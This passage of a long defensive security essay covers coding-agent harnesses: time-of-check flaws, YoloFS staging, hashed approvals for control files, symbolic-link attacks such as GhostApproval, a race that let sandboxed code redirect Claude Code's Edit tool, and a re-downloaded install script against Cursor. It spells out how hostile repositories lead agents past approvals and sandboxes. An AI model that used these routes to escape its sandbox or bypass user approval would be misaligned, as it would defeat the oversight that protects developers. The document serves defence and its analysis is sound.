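Watson prefers to put the check inside the kernel, at the point where the kernel uses the file and can hold the relevant object unchanged. Linux and several other systems provide frameworks for such checks. Watson cautions that these do not remove every timing flaw, but they avoid the one caused by copying the request twice. Debois's readers suggested using eBPF, which runs small checking programs in the Linux kernel, but a kernel check helps only if it attaches at the right place. An eBPF program that inspects the path as the call arrives still reads it before the kernel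 makes its own copy.

### What YoloFS adds

A filesystem handles every file access, whichever command makes it, so it can record and restrict changes without relying on predictions of what a command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build a Linux filesystem for coding agents. They began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and found that filters on command text are unreliable because many different commands can have the same effect on a file.

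YoloFS sits on top of the machine's ordinary filesystem and has three main functions:

- It holds the agent's changes in a staging area. The original files stay as they were until the user reviews the changes and commits them, and the agent cannot commit them itself.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
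- It applies access rules to paths. A rule can make a path read-only, block it, or ask the user when a command tries to use it. The agent cannot change the rules.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS's staging and snapshots on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, but they were still in the staging area, where a user could reject them.

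On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. User interruptions fell from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4. Reads and writes of a large staged file ran within about 2% of normal speed. In a longer test on the Linux kernel source, the main added delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

The record of each command is the part of YoloFS that helps most with changing contents. If an agent ran NVIDIA's build inside YoloFS, the report afterwards would list a newly created AGENTS.md. Without that report, the user and the agent might not notice the file before its instructions took effect.

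The model might not react properly, however. In one of the three tasks that Claude Code got wrong, a setup script overwrote two configuration files, and the model judged this normal for a dependency installation. It might well treat a new instruction file the same way. The tests involved damage that looked accidental, in projects of 10 to 41 lines, so they provide little evidence about how the model would handle text designed to persuade it. A read-only rule for AGENTS.md would be more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

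YoloFS also does not freeze what the agent reads. If the agent has no staged version of a file, it reads the live one from the ordinary filesystem, so a `git pull` in another terminal can still change the nested CLAUDE.md before the agent opens it. Running YoloFS over a snapshot would prevent this.

In Claude Code, a PreToolUse hook sends the agent's commands through YoloFS, but the harness reads settings and starts servers without a tool call, so those reads and servers would normally bypass YoloFS. PreToolUse hooks also fail open by default, so if the hook fails, a command could run directly on the real files. Setting `onFailure` to `"block"` prevents this.

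### Separating control files from the work area

Making the whole repository read-only would ensure that the agent gets the same contents that were checked, but a coding agent has to edit code. Instead, only the control files, which the harness reads or runs by itself, stay read-only. These include instruction files, settings, hooks, server programs and the scripts they call. The agent can still write to the source code, tests and build output.

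Codex already does part of this. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its default sandbox lets commands write to the project but keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only. The last two are protected when they exist as folders, so a team should test whether a command can create one that is missing. AGENTS.md is not protected, so a command in the default sandbox can rewrite the instructions for the next session, though it can't change the settings.

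OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a beta feature that lets a team add its own rules. A profile can make the project writable but a named path inside it read-only, which also prevents commands from creating, renaming or deleting files there. The rules have to cover `AGENTS.md`, `AGENTS.override.md` and any fallback names.

Nested instruction files are harder to make read-only. An AGENTS.md file may appear in any folder, but OpenAI advises against using wildcard patterns for read-only rules on Linux and Windows, where support is less consistent. The team has to list exact paths or make whole subfolders read-only.

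When a rule uses a wildcard to block reads, Codex on some systems may look up the matching files before the sandbox starts. The rule might then miss a matching file created later, so a secret file that a build step generates could remain readable.

These rules bind the commands that Codex runs. They don't stop a developer's `git pull` or an installer running in another terminal, so the control files also need to come from a snapshot. For *parcel-rates*, a launcher could combine the two like this:

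1. Check out the chosen commit in a new folder, then install the dependencies and build the project in a disposable container without credentials.
2. Copy the result to local storage where only the launcher can write, and scan the copy.
3. Make a second copy from the scanned one for the agent to edit.
4. Mount AGENTS.md, the agent configuration file and `setup.sh` from the scanned copy over the same files in the editable one, as read-only files.
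5. Block the creation of other instruction and configuration files named in the inventory. Where the sandbox can't do this, watch for them and stop the session if one appears.

Watching is weaker than blocking because the agent may read a new file before the watcher reacts. It is still better than leaving NVIDIA's hostile AGENTS.md unnoticed for the rest of the session.

The division is harder to apply to files such as a Makefile or a test script, which the agent may have to edit and then run. Making them read-only would often keep the agent from doing its task, and no check can cover every version in advance because the agent writes new ones as it works. These files therefore belong in the work area, and the sandbox has to limit what they can do when they run.

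The agent may also have a good reason to change a control file. It can write the proposed version under another name in the work area, and a person reviews it before the launcher includes it in the next snapshot. This is slower than OpenAI's suggestion of letting the agent update AGENTS.md directly after each correction, but an injected instruction can reach the next session's AGENTS.md only if a reviewer approves the change.

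## Deciding when an earlier approval expires

A launcher that builds snapshots can prompt for a review whenever a control file changes, but most developers rely on the approval the agent saved when they first opened the folder. Suppose a developer trusts *parcel-rates* on 2 March, when its configuration names one harmless MCP server. On 20 July, an attacker uses a colleague's stolen account to commit a different command for that server. The developer pulls the change on 21 July and opens the agent, which starts the new program without asking for approval again. The exposure window is 141 days, so the attacker did not need to time the change precisely.

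It makes more sense for an approval to expire when the approved contents change than after a set time, so the tool has to record what the contents were. A time limit would have helped very little here. If the approval had expired every 30 days, the developer would have renewed it four times before the attack, with nothing new to look at, and the 30 June renewal would still have been valid on 21 July.

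### Mindgard's study of three agents

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all tied the user's trust to the folder's path. If a later commit changed the command of an MCP server, the agent ran the new command the next time the user opened the folder.

In Claude Code, the altered server could keep its old name in `.mcp.json`. Billieres independently found the same weakness. Claude Code stored an approved server's name as plain text and never checked the command again. Mindgard counted nine more routes in Claude Code, all through version-controlled files that load automatically. Some run commands, while others leak data or inject instructions into the prompt. Mindgard's article doesn't list them, so a team has to work from its own inventory.

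In Codex, a changed project file could affect the sandbox mode, approval policy and model provider. OpenAI's current reference says Codex ignores provider settings in project files, so a changed file may no longer affect the provider. Mindgard says Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to revoke earlier trust. Gemini CLI listed the project's servers when it first asked the user to trust the project, but didn't ask again when the servers changed.

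Mindgard reported all three cases within two weeks in February 2026 and published them later that year. Anthropic closed its report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational / P5" and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". Nobody disputed what the tools did, but the vendors didn't consider it a vulnerability.

### Cursor's fix and VS Code's change of rule

Cursor had treated a very similar flaw as a vulnerability the year before. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how Check Point's researchers committed an MCP server with a harmless command, approved it as the victim would, and then replaced the command with one that gave an attacker remote access. Cursor had tied the approval to the server's name, so it ran the replacement silently every time the project opened.

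Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that even adding a space to the configuration triggered a new approval prompt. OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needs write access to a branch the victim uses or to files on the victim's machine.

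Mindgard also cites VS Code as a tool that asks for approval again. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code*, users had to confirm that they trusted a server after adding it or changing its configuration, unless they started it directly from the configuration file.

The rule has since changed. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, servers defined in a project now inherit the trust given to the whole folder and can start without a separate prompt. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* says that the command for resetting trust in MCP servers doesn't affect these servers. To withdraw trust from one, a user has to stop trusting the folder or disable the server. VS Code is now closer to the vendors Mindgard criticises, which weakens the argument that the rest of the industry has settled on asking for approval again.

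### Whether trust should cover future commits

Anthropic told Mindgard that trusting a workspace means trusting what the repository will contain later, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to control changes. A good argument for this is that a reviewer sees the whole change and its purpose, while prompting on each laptop makes every developer repeat the review with less information. VS Code likewise describes trust in a folder as a judgement about the project's authors and maintainers. Anyone who can change an MCP server can usually also change the tests or the build script, which developers run after a pull without thinking about it.

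OpenAI raised the problem of prompt fatigue. People who see the same question often enough stop reading it, and a developer who uses several tools might have to approve the same change in each one.

Mindgard replies that the trust dialog contains no warning that users are also approving every future commit. Trust that a user granted in January also covers commits from a contractor who joins in July, or from a thief with a stolen access token. Reviewers can miss a dangerous change, because they have to notice one altered word in a pull request of perhaps forty files and know that the word starts a program. Mindgard also argues that new prompts would be too rare to cause fatigue, because these files stay the same for months.

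Mindgard also compares the agents to GitHub Actions, which may require a maintainer's approval before it runs workflows for a pull request from a fork. The comparison is weaker than it looks because that rule covers proposals from outsiders, whereas the attacks here begin after a change has reached a branch the developer uses.

There is little evidence about fatigue on either side. Mindgard gives no figures for how often the files change. In *Enable MCP Notifiat*, a Cursor user, James_Swirhun, reported in early 2026 that newer versions no longer displayed a notice when a project's MCP file changed and instead left the server disabled. Cursor's staff said they had deliberately removed the notice to reduce "popup spam" at startup. This supports OpenAI's concern, but the staff gave no numbers, and some notices may have appeared when nothing had changed. Cursor's change also shows that a tool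 can stop prompting users for approval and still not run the new command.

On balance, asking for approval again is worthwhile when one of the few files that start programs or loosen permissions changes, but prompting for every changed file would be a mistake. Those few files can take effect as soon as the agent opens, before the model or its permission rules are involved. Some changes to them also never pass through code review. The malicious npm packages described earlier, for instance, wrote their hooks straight into the developer's copy of the repository. The vendors are right that a new approval doesn't stop hostile source code, so it can't replace code review or a sandbox.

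### What the tools do with a changed file

The current behaviour differs between hooks and MCP servers, even within one tool.

| Tool and item | After the user has trusted the folder |
|---|---|
| Codex, hooks | Skips a changed definition until the user reviews it |
| Codex, MCP servers | Starts them on the strength of folder trust |
| Gemini CLI, hooks | Treats a changed name or command as a new hook and warns the user |
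| Gemini CLI, MCP servers | Loaded changes without a new question in Mindgard's study |
| Claude Code, hooks | Has no review step like the one in Codex |
| Claude Code, MCP servers | Loaded changes without a new question in Mindgard's study |
| Cursor, MCP servers | Asked again from version 1.3; some 2026 versions disabled the server silently |
| VS Code, project MCP servers | Can start them without a separate prompt |

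According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, if a hook no longer matches its approved hash, Codex warns the user at startup and directs them to the review screen. Hooks that come with plugins need the same review. A command-line option bypasses the review for one run and is intended for automation that has already checked its hooks elsewhere. A team should search its scripts for that option.

Codex 0.147.0 still did not review MCP servers this way or check the scripts they run, according to a guide that builds on work by Datadog Security Labs. The server processes also run outside the sandbox that contains the agent's own commands. An attacker who can edit the project's configuration would therefore choose a server over a hook.

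Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* gives a `git pull` as an example of how a hook might change, and says the user gets a warning before the changed hook runs. It is unclear whether the warning waits for an answer. Gabay found that a hook that arrived through a `git pull` could run in a folder the user had already trusted. Google describes the folder trust feature as disabled by default, so a team has to check that its developers have switched it on.

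In Claude Code, a single later commit might add a server and approve it. Anthropic says that in an untrusted folder, the commands for listing and inspecting servers ignore any approval committed to the repository. This implies that such an approval counts once the user has trusted the folder. The earlier test with a harmless server can check this if the team adds the server and its approval after trusting the folder. A second run should change the command of a server the user has already approved.

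### Tying an approval to the contents

A team doesn't have to wait for the vendors, because its launcher can keep its own record of what someone approved. Mindgard proposes hashing the relevant files at approval, hashing them again at each session start, and asking the user if anything differs. SHA-256, a standard hash function, is suitable because nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The approval remains valid only if

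SHA-256(contents of p now) = hash recorded for p

for every listed path p, and no listed file has appeared or disappeared. The second condition matters because a new settings file has no earlier hash to contradict. Deleting a file can also have an effect: if someone removes CLAUDE.md, Claude Code may start reading an AGENTS.md that it previously ignored.

#### Which files to include

Mindgard's list consists of `.mcp.json`, `.codex/config.toml`, `.gemini/settings.json` and any files they refer to. The rest are in the inventory and include Claude Code's settings files and any skills or custom commands that contain shell commands.

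Instruction files change more often and don't start programs directly, so a team could scan each new version of CLAUDE.md automatically and reserve the approval prompt for the other files. CloneGuard's *Claude Code Setup* describes a similar cache. CloneGuard skips files whose SHA-256 hashes it has already recorded and scans a file again if even one byte changes.

Hashing the whole file is safer than hashing selected fields. Billieres suggests hashing each server's command, arguments, environment, address and type, which would avoid a prompt when someone only changes the spacing. But Anthropic's documentation describes another field, `headersHelper`, which names a helper that Claude Code runs to produce login details for a remote server. An attacker could change that field without affecting Billieres's hash.

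#### Including the scripts

As *parcel-rates* showed, the record must also cover scripts such as `setup.sh`. But a script may call a second script or choose a file while it runs, so a tool can't reliably follow every reference. A simpler policy is to keep all such scripts in one folder, hash everything in it, and reject any hook or server that runs a repository file from elsewhere. Scripts that load code from the rest of the project need to be rewritten or run in a sandbox.

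Configurations that download programs need to specify an exact version number. The sample configuration in Microsoft's reference requests the latest version of a browser-control server, so the program can change while the configuration and its hash stay the same. Even an exact version number doesn't guarantee the program's contents, so a locally stored copy with its own hash is safer.

#### Where to keep the record

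The approval record belongs outside the repository, because otherwise a commit that changes a file could also update its hash. The developer's home folder is safer, but any program running under the developer's account can usually write there.

In Codex, another program can mark a hook as reviewed without the user ever seeing the review screen. sidekick, a tool that protects unsaved work in the Neovim editor from coding agents, does this for convenience by calculating the same hash as Codex and writing it into the user's Codex configuration. A malicious install script could do the same. A launcher can avoid the problem by keeping its approval record under a separate account, where the agent and the project's scripts cannot change it.

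#### What to show the user

A hash can show that a file has changed but not how, so the launcher also has to save a copy of the approved contents. It can then display the old and new lines side by side. It can't rely on an earlier commit for the old lines, since some of these files may be outside version control.

For *parcel-rates*, the most useful message would be that the server called "rates" used to run one program and will now run another. The user should also see any added or deleted files and any changes to the scripts. Mindgard suggests naming the person who made the commit. That can help the user decide whom to ask, but the name is weak evidence of who made the commit, because Git lets people enter any name and an attacker using a stolen account would appear under its owner's name.

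#### What to do after a refusal

Mindgard advises saving the new hashes if the user approves the change, and otherwise refusing to start the affected configuration. But if the changed item was a hook that blocks dangerous tool calls, skipping it removes a protection. Codex skips changed hooks, so a commit with a trivial edit to a project's security hook could disable the hook until someone reviews the new version.

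By default, the launcher should not start the agent after a refusal. It could offer to start with the last approved versions of all the control files, which it has already saved. Nobody is available to approve changes during an unattended run, so the launcher should treat any difference from the approved files as a refusal. It also has to explain what it did, or developers may conclude that the tool is broken and look for a way around it. The Cursor user in the forum thread had to work out why the server had stopped.

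### Hashing what the agent actually loads

A file can still change between the hash comparison and its use. Suppose the launcher hashes the configuration file at 10:20:00 and finds a match. An update replaces the file at 10:20:02, and at 10:20:03 the agent opens it and runs contents that the approval didn't cover. The window has shrunk from 141 days to three seconds, but an install script that is still running could easily write to the file in that time.

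The remedies are the same as for a scan. A vendor can make the harness read the file once, compare the hash of those bytes with the recorded hash, and take its settings from the same bytes. A launcher has to hash a snapshot and give the agent that snapshot.

The hook should also run scripts from a protected copy. The harness usually passes a script's path to another program, such as a shell, which opens the file itself. If `setup.sh` is hashed and then run by name in the working folder, it can change between the two steps.

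Mindgard's procedure compares hashes only when a session starts, so it misses changes to files that the agent loads or runs later. Each later load needs its own comparison, unless the files come from a snapshot.

### Estimating the number of prompts

How much fatigue this causes depends mostly on how often the listed files change. As an invented example, take a project with 40 commits a week, of which 1 in 200 touches a listed file:

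40 × 1/200 = 0.2 prompts a week

That is one prompt every five weeks, which a developer can reasonably be expected to read. If 1 commit in 20 touched a listed file, the same project would produce two prompts a week. The team should then probably shorten its list or move frequently edited scripts elsewhere.

A team can replace these figures with its own by running the two commands below in a full clone of the repository. The first counts the past year's commits, and the second counts those that touched the listed paths. The paths are examples, which the team would replace with the ones from the inventory.

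```
git rev-list --count --no-merges --since="1 year ago" HEAD
git rev-list --count --no-merges --full-history --since="1 year ago" HEAD -- .mcp.json .claude .codex .gemini setup.sh
```

For the invented project, the results would be about 2,080 and 10. Dividing the second number by 52 gives the weekly rate.

The count will often be too high, because a developer who pulls three such commits at once gets only one prompt. It can also be too low, because Git's history doesn't include changes to downloaded programs or files that an install step writes. A trial in which the launcher logs differences without prompting anyone would account for both effects, but the launcher wouldn't protect against changed files during the trial.

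The rate is also for one developer in one repository. Someone working in ten similar projects would see two prompts a week, and in a team of 25, each change would produce 25 prompts. If that is too many, one reviewer can approve the new contents and distribute the hashes to everyone's machines through the organisation's managed settings or software updates. A launcher shared by all the team's agents would also avoid the overlapping prompts that OpenAI described.

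## Checking the file that is actually opened or written

Hashing control files and serving them from a snapshot protects the files that someone listed in advance. The agent also edits files that couldn't be listed beforehand, so the harness has to allow or block each edit when the model requests it. The harness bases that decision on a path, but the write changes whatever file the path leads to when the write happens.

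### How one path can lead to two files

The usual cause is a symbolic link, an entry in a folder that points to another path. A program that opens the link normally gets the file at that path, with no indication that it followed a link. Git stores links with a project's other files, so an ordinary clone includes them, but not the Git settings behind GitSpawn.

A link can take the place of a file. If `zones.json` in *parcel-rates* is a link to a settings file in the developer's home folder, editing `zones.json` changes that settings file. The link can be in the repository from the start, so the attacker doesn't have to time anything.

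A link can also replace a parent directory. Suppose the agent needs to write `data/eu/rates.json`. When the harness checks the path, `data` is an ordinary folder in the project. Before the harness writes, another program replaces `data` with a link to a folder elsewhere. The path is the same and `rates.json` is not a link, but the harness writes outside the project. Bishop and Dilger's formula describes this danger.

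### GhostApproval and the wrong name in the approval box

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, reports tests of how six coding assistants handle symbolic links. The researchers made a repository with a link that was named like a project settings file but pointed to the file that lists which keys may log in to the developer's machine. In the README, they asked the assistant to add a line to the "settings", and that line was the attacker's key. All six assistants could be led to write outside the project this way.

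| Assistant | What the user saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Report rejected; current versions warn about links |
| Cursor | A proposed change with the link's name | Fixed in 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed |
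| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged, no fix yet |

The three vendors that fixed the flaw did so 83 to 98 days after Wiz reported it. The Hacker News found no sign of real attacks using the technique. It also notes that Adversa AI had published the same pattern in May under the name SymJack, after testing six agents, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. The problem therefore affects more agents than those Wiz listed.

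Reading through a link can also be harmful. Augment followed a link to a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and repeated the file's contents in the chat without asking the user.

In Amazon Q, Augment and Claude Code, the model detected where the link led. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the supposed settings file as a shell configuration file, but the prompt named only `project_settings.json` as the file to edit. The harness could have put the real path in the prompt without the model's help, because finding a link's destination is a routine request to the operating system.

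#### Why no race is needed

In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the link was already in place when the user saw the approval prompt, and it still led to the same place afterwards. The user approved the link's name, but the harness wrote to its target, so the write would have gone to the wrong file even with no delay after the approval. Because nothing had to change between the approval and the write, this is not a TOCTOU flaw by MITRE's definition. Wiz classifies it as link following combined with a misleading user interface.

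Amazon Q and Windsurf also wrote the file before the user could decide, so showing the correct path would not have helped their users in time. An Undo button can remove an attacker's key, but the attacker may already have been able to use it while the user was reading the screen.

#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic told Wiz that the attack falls outside its threat model, because the user has trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent means little if the prompt hides what the user is agreeing to.

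Wiz has the better argument, because the file is outside the folder and the user never saw its name. Anthropic's reasoning is more convincing for a project's own hooks and servers, since trust in a folder can plausibly cover everything inside it.

Anthropic has changed its product more than its stated position. On 7 July, it told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had shipped a link warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so the warning may not have covered every kind of edit or every interface. In November, 송 (2026) reported in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* that a security researcher claimed Claude Code's VS Code extension still hid a link's destination in version 2.1.322, although the command-line version showed it. Anthropic had closed the researcher's report as informative. Teams that use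 the extension can test this with a harmless link.

### The gap between Claude Code's sandbox and its Edit tool

A prompt that shows the correct path is not enough if the path can change afterwards. The best-documented case in a coding agent is in Claude Code and depends on how it divides authority between two processes.

Anthropic explains that the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The tools that edit files run outside it, in the harness's own process. A test script in the sandbox can normally write only inside the project, because the operating system blocks writes elsewhere. The Edit tool can write wherever the user can, and only the harness's permission check restricts it. An attacker whose code runs in the sandbox therefore has a reason to redirect the Edit tool.

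An early version of this attack needed no precise timing. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes how a sandboxed program could create a link to a location outside the project, and Claude Code would then follow it without asking the user. Neither process could write outside the project alone, but together they could. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.64. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 10.0 under one version of the scoring system and 7.7 under a later one, so such scores are only a rough guide.

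#### Where the check and the write came apart

Jha, in *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, describes a subtler flaw that the security firm CodeAnt AI found in Claude Code 2.1.217 on macOS in July 2026. The Edit tool worked in this order:

1. The harness resolved the path, meaning that it followed any links to find the real location, and applied its permission rules.
2. It resolved the path again and compared the results.
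3. It created any missing folders.
4. It looked up the path by name once more and wrote the file.

The second comparison would have caught a directory replaced before it ran, but a sandboxed program could still replace one between the comparison and the write. The program was allowed to do this because it changed only an entry inside the project. Claude Code also did not follow links in the last part of the path, but this did not prevent the attack because the replaced directory was higher up.

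The attacker also needs the agent to edit the right path at the right time. In CodeAnt's scenario, a developer asks Claude to run a project's tests and fix any failures. A test reports that a file is missing at a certain path in the project, and Claude creates it. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code automatically approves edits inside the project, so the user sees no prompt.

#### How reliable the attack was

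The attack overwrote the outside file in all three clean runs, and the harness recorded no permission denials. In control runs, Claude Code refused a direct edit to the outside file, and macOS refused a direct write by the sandboxed program. In another control, the program left the directory alone, and the same edit stayed inside the project. These results are strong evidence that replacing the directory caused the escape.

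They are weaker evidence about the success rate. An attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about once in twenty attempts:

0.37³ ≈ 0.05

The tests also used a script in place of the model, so they don't measure how often Claude would follow the hostile test's instruction to create the file. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a developer may run the tests many times a day.

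The attack could change any file the user could write to. In another test, the researchers changed the source code of a neighbouring project, and a development tool that reloads changed code ran it outside the sandbox. Jha notes that running code this way requires such a tool to be active already.

#### Affected versions and the fix

CodeAnt reported the flaw on 22 July 2026, and Anthropic rated it High (7.7) two days later. Jha could not confirm a fix. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect* (rulestack, 2026) later reported that CVE-2026-88968 affects versions below 2.1.251, and its description matches CodeAnt's finding. The update should still be tested, because a version number doesn't show whether a fix closes the gap or only narrows it.

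Jha recommended that users who couldn't yet update approve each edit by hand in untrusted repositories. This lets them question an odd request, but it doesn't stop the race, because the path would still be correct when the prompt showed it.

CodeAnt read the code of the Write tool and found the same order of steps, but didn't test an attack on it. Other parts of a harness also write files. OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* describes how Claude Code's `/copy` command saved text to a predictable path, where another user of the same machine could plant a link. Anthropic fixed that in version 2.1.128. A vendor therefore has to fix every part of the harness that writes files, or an attacker can use the one it missed.

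On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, so a hostile test can write outside the project without redirecting the Edit tool.

### Repairs from weakest to strongest

#### Resolve the real path and show it

Wiz recommends that tools follow any links before asking for approval, warn if the real location is outside the project, and never write before the user agrees. This fixes the misleading prompt in GhostApproval, and every agent should do it.

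It is still the weakest repair because it depends on the user's attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as prompts increased. Most of those approvals were probably harmless, but someone who says yes that often may not notice an unusual path.

The harness can also get the comparison wrong if it treats paths as text. Cybernews' *Hackers can overwrite sensitive files on macOS using a filename trick* describes a warning from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. The macOS filesystem treats some different spellings as the same name, such as one with "ß" and one with "ss", so a rule that blocks one spelling may let the other through, even without a link or a race. An attacker could use this to bypass file restrictions in Deno, a program for running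 JavaScript. It is safer to compare the identity numbers that the filesystem assigns to each file.

#### Check again just before writing

A second check catches a link that appeared while the user was reading the prompt. But the write still looks up the path after that check, so another program can change the path between the two. Claude Code 2.1.217 had a second check, and CodeAnt's attack still succeeded. Watson's attacks on system call wrappers showed that moving the check closer to the write would help less than it seems.

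#### Check and write through one handle

When a program opens a file or folder, the operating system gives it a handle, a reference to that particular object. If someone later gives the name to another object, the handle still refers to the original. The harness can therefore open an existing file once, check what it has opened, and read or write through the same handle.

Creating or replacing a file takes more care because the harness needs a handle to the folder. Editing tools often write the new text to a temporary file and rename it over the old one, and both operations look up names in that folder. Jha recommends starting from a handle to the project's main folder and opening each folder along the path relative to the one before, while refusing links. The harness then creates missing folders, writes the temporary file and renames it, all relative to the handles it has kept. If it has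 to reopen anything, it should confirm that the new handle refers to the same object.

This removes the gap that CodeAnt exploited. But the vendor has to write every step correctly in each part of the harness that touches files. A handle also doesn't stop a file's contents from changing, so the harness still has to scan and use the same copy in memory.

#### Have the operating system refuse to leave the folder

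Linux can enforce the limit during the lookup. The manual page *openat2(2)* describes a system call, available since Linux 5.6, that takes a folder's handle, a path and a set of rules. With the rule `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any part of the lookup would leave that folder. The call also fails if another program changes the path during the lookup and the kernel can't rule out an escape through `..`. In that case, the harness may try again.

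The older flag `O_NOFOLLOW` refuses a link only in the last part of the path. In a message proposing the Linux feature, Sarai stressed that the "beneath" rule covers every part of the path, and gave unpacking archives as an obvious use. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent, which replaced an earlier version that was insecure because of a bug.

The call returns a handle, so the harness can open the parent folder this way and then create and rename files relative to that handle. If it instead wrote to the full path by name, the flaw would return.

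`RESOLVE_BENEATH` still allows symbolic links that stay inside the project. A file named `notes.txt` could be a link to `.claude/settings.json`, and an edit to the notes would then change the agent's permissions. The harness can prevent this with `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, which rejects any path that contains a link. According to the manual, using it everywhere can break ordinary setups, since links are common. A sensible compromise is to refuse links for writes, and to allow reads through links that stay inside the project once the harness has checked the file they lead to.

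macOS has no `openat2`, but a program can open folders one at a time in the way Jha describes, or use the flag `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` to refuse links anywhere in a path. On Windows, a program can open files relative to a folder's handle through the lower-level call `NtCreateFile`. Both take more work than a single rule that keeps the lookup inside a folder.

Another option on all three systems is to sandbox the file tools too. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex restricts commands with the sandbox features of macOS, Linux and Windows. If the process that edits files has similar limits, a redirected write fails just as the direct write failed in CodeAnt's control test.

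This works only if the sandbox's rules are correct. CodeAnt AI separately showed that Claude Code on macOS could misread special characters in a project folder's name as a pattern. The sandbox then allowed writes to a neighbouring project, even without a race between check and use.

Writes can do harm even when they stay inside the project. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a code formatter installed in the project folder. If the developer's editor runs the formatter on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox.

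### One edit in both sequences

Suppose a hostile test in *parcel-rates* reports that `data/eu/rates.json` is missing. The developer has asked the agent to fix failing tests, so the model requests an edit to create the file. The folders `data` and `eu` already exist. The weak sequence checks the path twice and writes to the file by name. The strong sequence uses handles throughout.

| Step | Weak sequence | Strong sequence |
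|---|---|---|
| Find the location | The harness resolves the path and finds that it is inside the project | The harness opens the project folder, then `data`, then `eu`, refusing links, and keeps the handles |
| Check permission | The rules allow the edit, and a second lookup gives the same location | The rules allow an edit in the folder that the harness has opened |
| Attacker's change | The test program replaces `data` with a link to another project | The test program makes the same replacement |
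| Write | The harness looks up the full path again and follows the link | The harness writes a temporary file in `eu` through its handle and renames it there |
| Result | The edit overwrites a file in the other project | The edit stays in the original `eu` folder |

If the test program had replaced `data` with a link before the strong sequence began, the harness would have refused the edit when it tried to open the folder. It would also refuse a link that arrived with the clone, as in GhostApproval, if the link took the place of a folder. To stop a link that takes the place of a file, the harness also has to refuse links when it opens the file itself.

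In the strong sequence, the original folder may have been renamed, so the agent might not find its new file under `data/eu`. The harness should look up the path again after writing and report an error if it no longer leads to the same folder. This lookup is also open to a race, but the race can only cause a wrong message, because the write has already gone to the right place.

A team that can't change its agent can have the launcher reject any snapshot with a link that leads outside the project. This blocks GhostApproval's links before the model reads the README. A test can still create such a link during the session, and to protect against that, the team needs a patched version of the agent or a container that holds nothing else worth overwriting.

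## When the model checks something and acts on it later

A harness can check a file and write to it through one handle, but a model can't. The model has only the text that the harness put into its context earlier, and each later tool call looks the file up again. Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up *parcel-rates*. The model reads `setup.sh` at 10:00, finds nothing wrong and starts the tests. At 10:04 a test rewrites the script. At 10:05 the model runs `setup.sh` by name, having checked only the old version.

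This is an identity failure with a five-minute window. The permission rules don't prevent it because they cover the command, not the model's reason for running it.

### A script that the agent downloaded twice

*Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* (Lavi, 2026) describes a case that the security company Arnica found in Cursor. A user asked the agent, which was running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install a tool from a website. The agent searched the web for the tool, read the installation script, and downloaded and examined the program that the script would install. It decided that the installation was safe and ran the site's one-line install command, which downloads the script again and passes it straight to a shell.

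The attacker's server recognised the second request and returned a different script, which could read the developer's environment variables and send them to the attacker. As proof, the researchers took only the first three characters of a GitHub token. Cursor's agent normally hides such values if a user asks for them, but this affects only what the model writes, so a shell command can still read them.

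The attacker's server chose what to send each time, so a faster agent would have been just as vulnerable. Lavi's repair is to use a single download:

1. Download the script once and save it where other programs can't change it.
2. Inspect the saved copy.
3. Run the saved copy instead of the site's install command.

Lavi also suggests recording a hash of the inspected script. The hash has to come from the inspected copy or from an independent source. In Arnica's test, the harmless script verified its own download against the attacker's server, which proves nothing because the attacker controls that server. Anything else the script downloads needs a hash from one of the same two sources.

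Telling the model to follow these steps is not enough. In the test, the model already had a copy of the script and still chose the one-line command, while a weaker model, Composer 1.5, ran the command without reading the script. It is safer for the harness to offer an install tool that carries out all three steps, and to block downloads from ordinary shell commands. A rule that only checks for suspicious command text is much weaker. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 command denylists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

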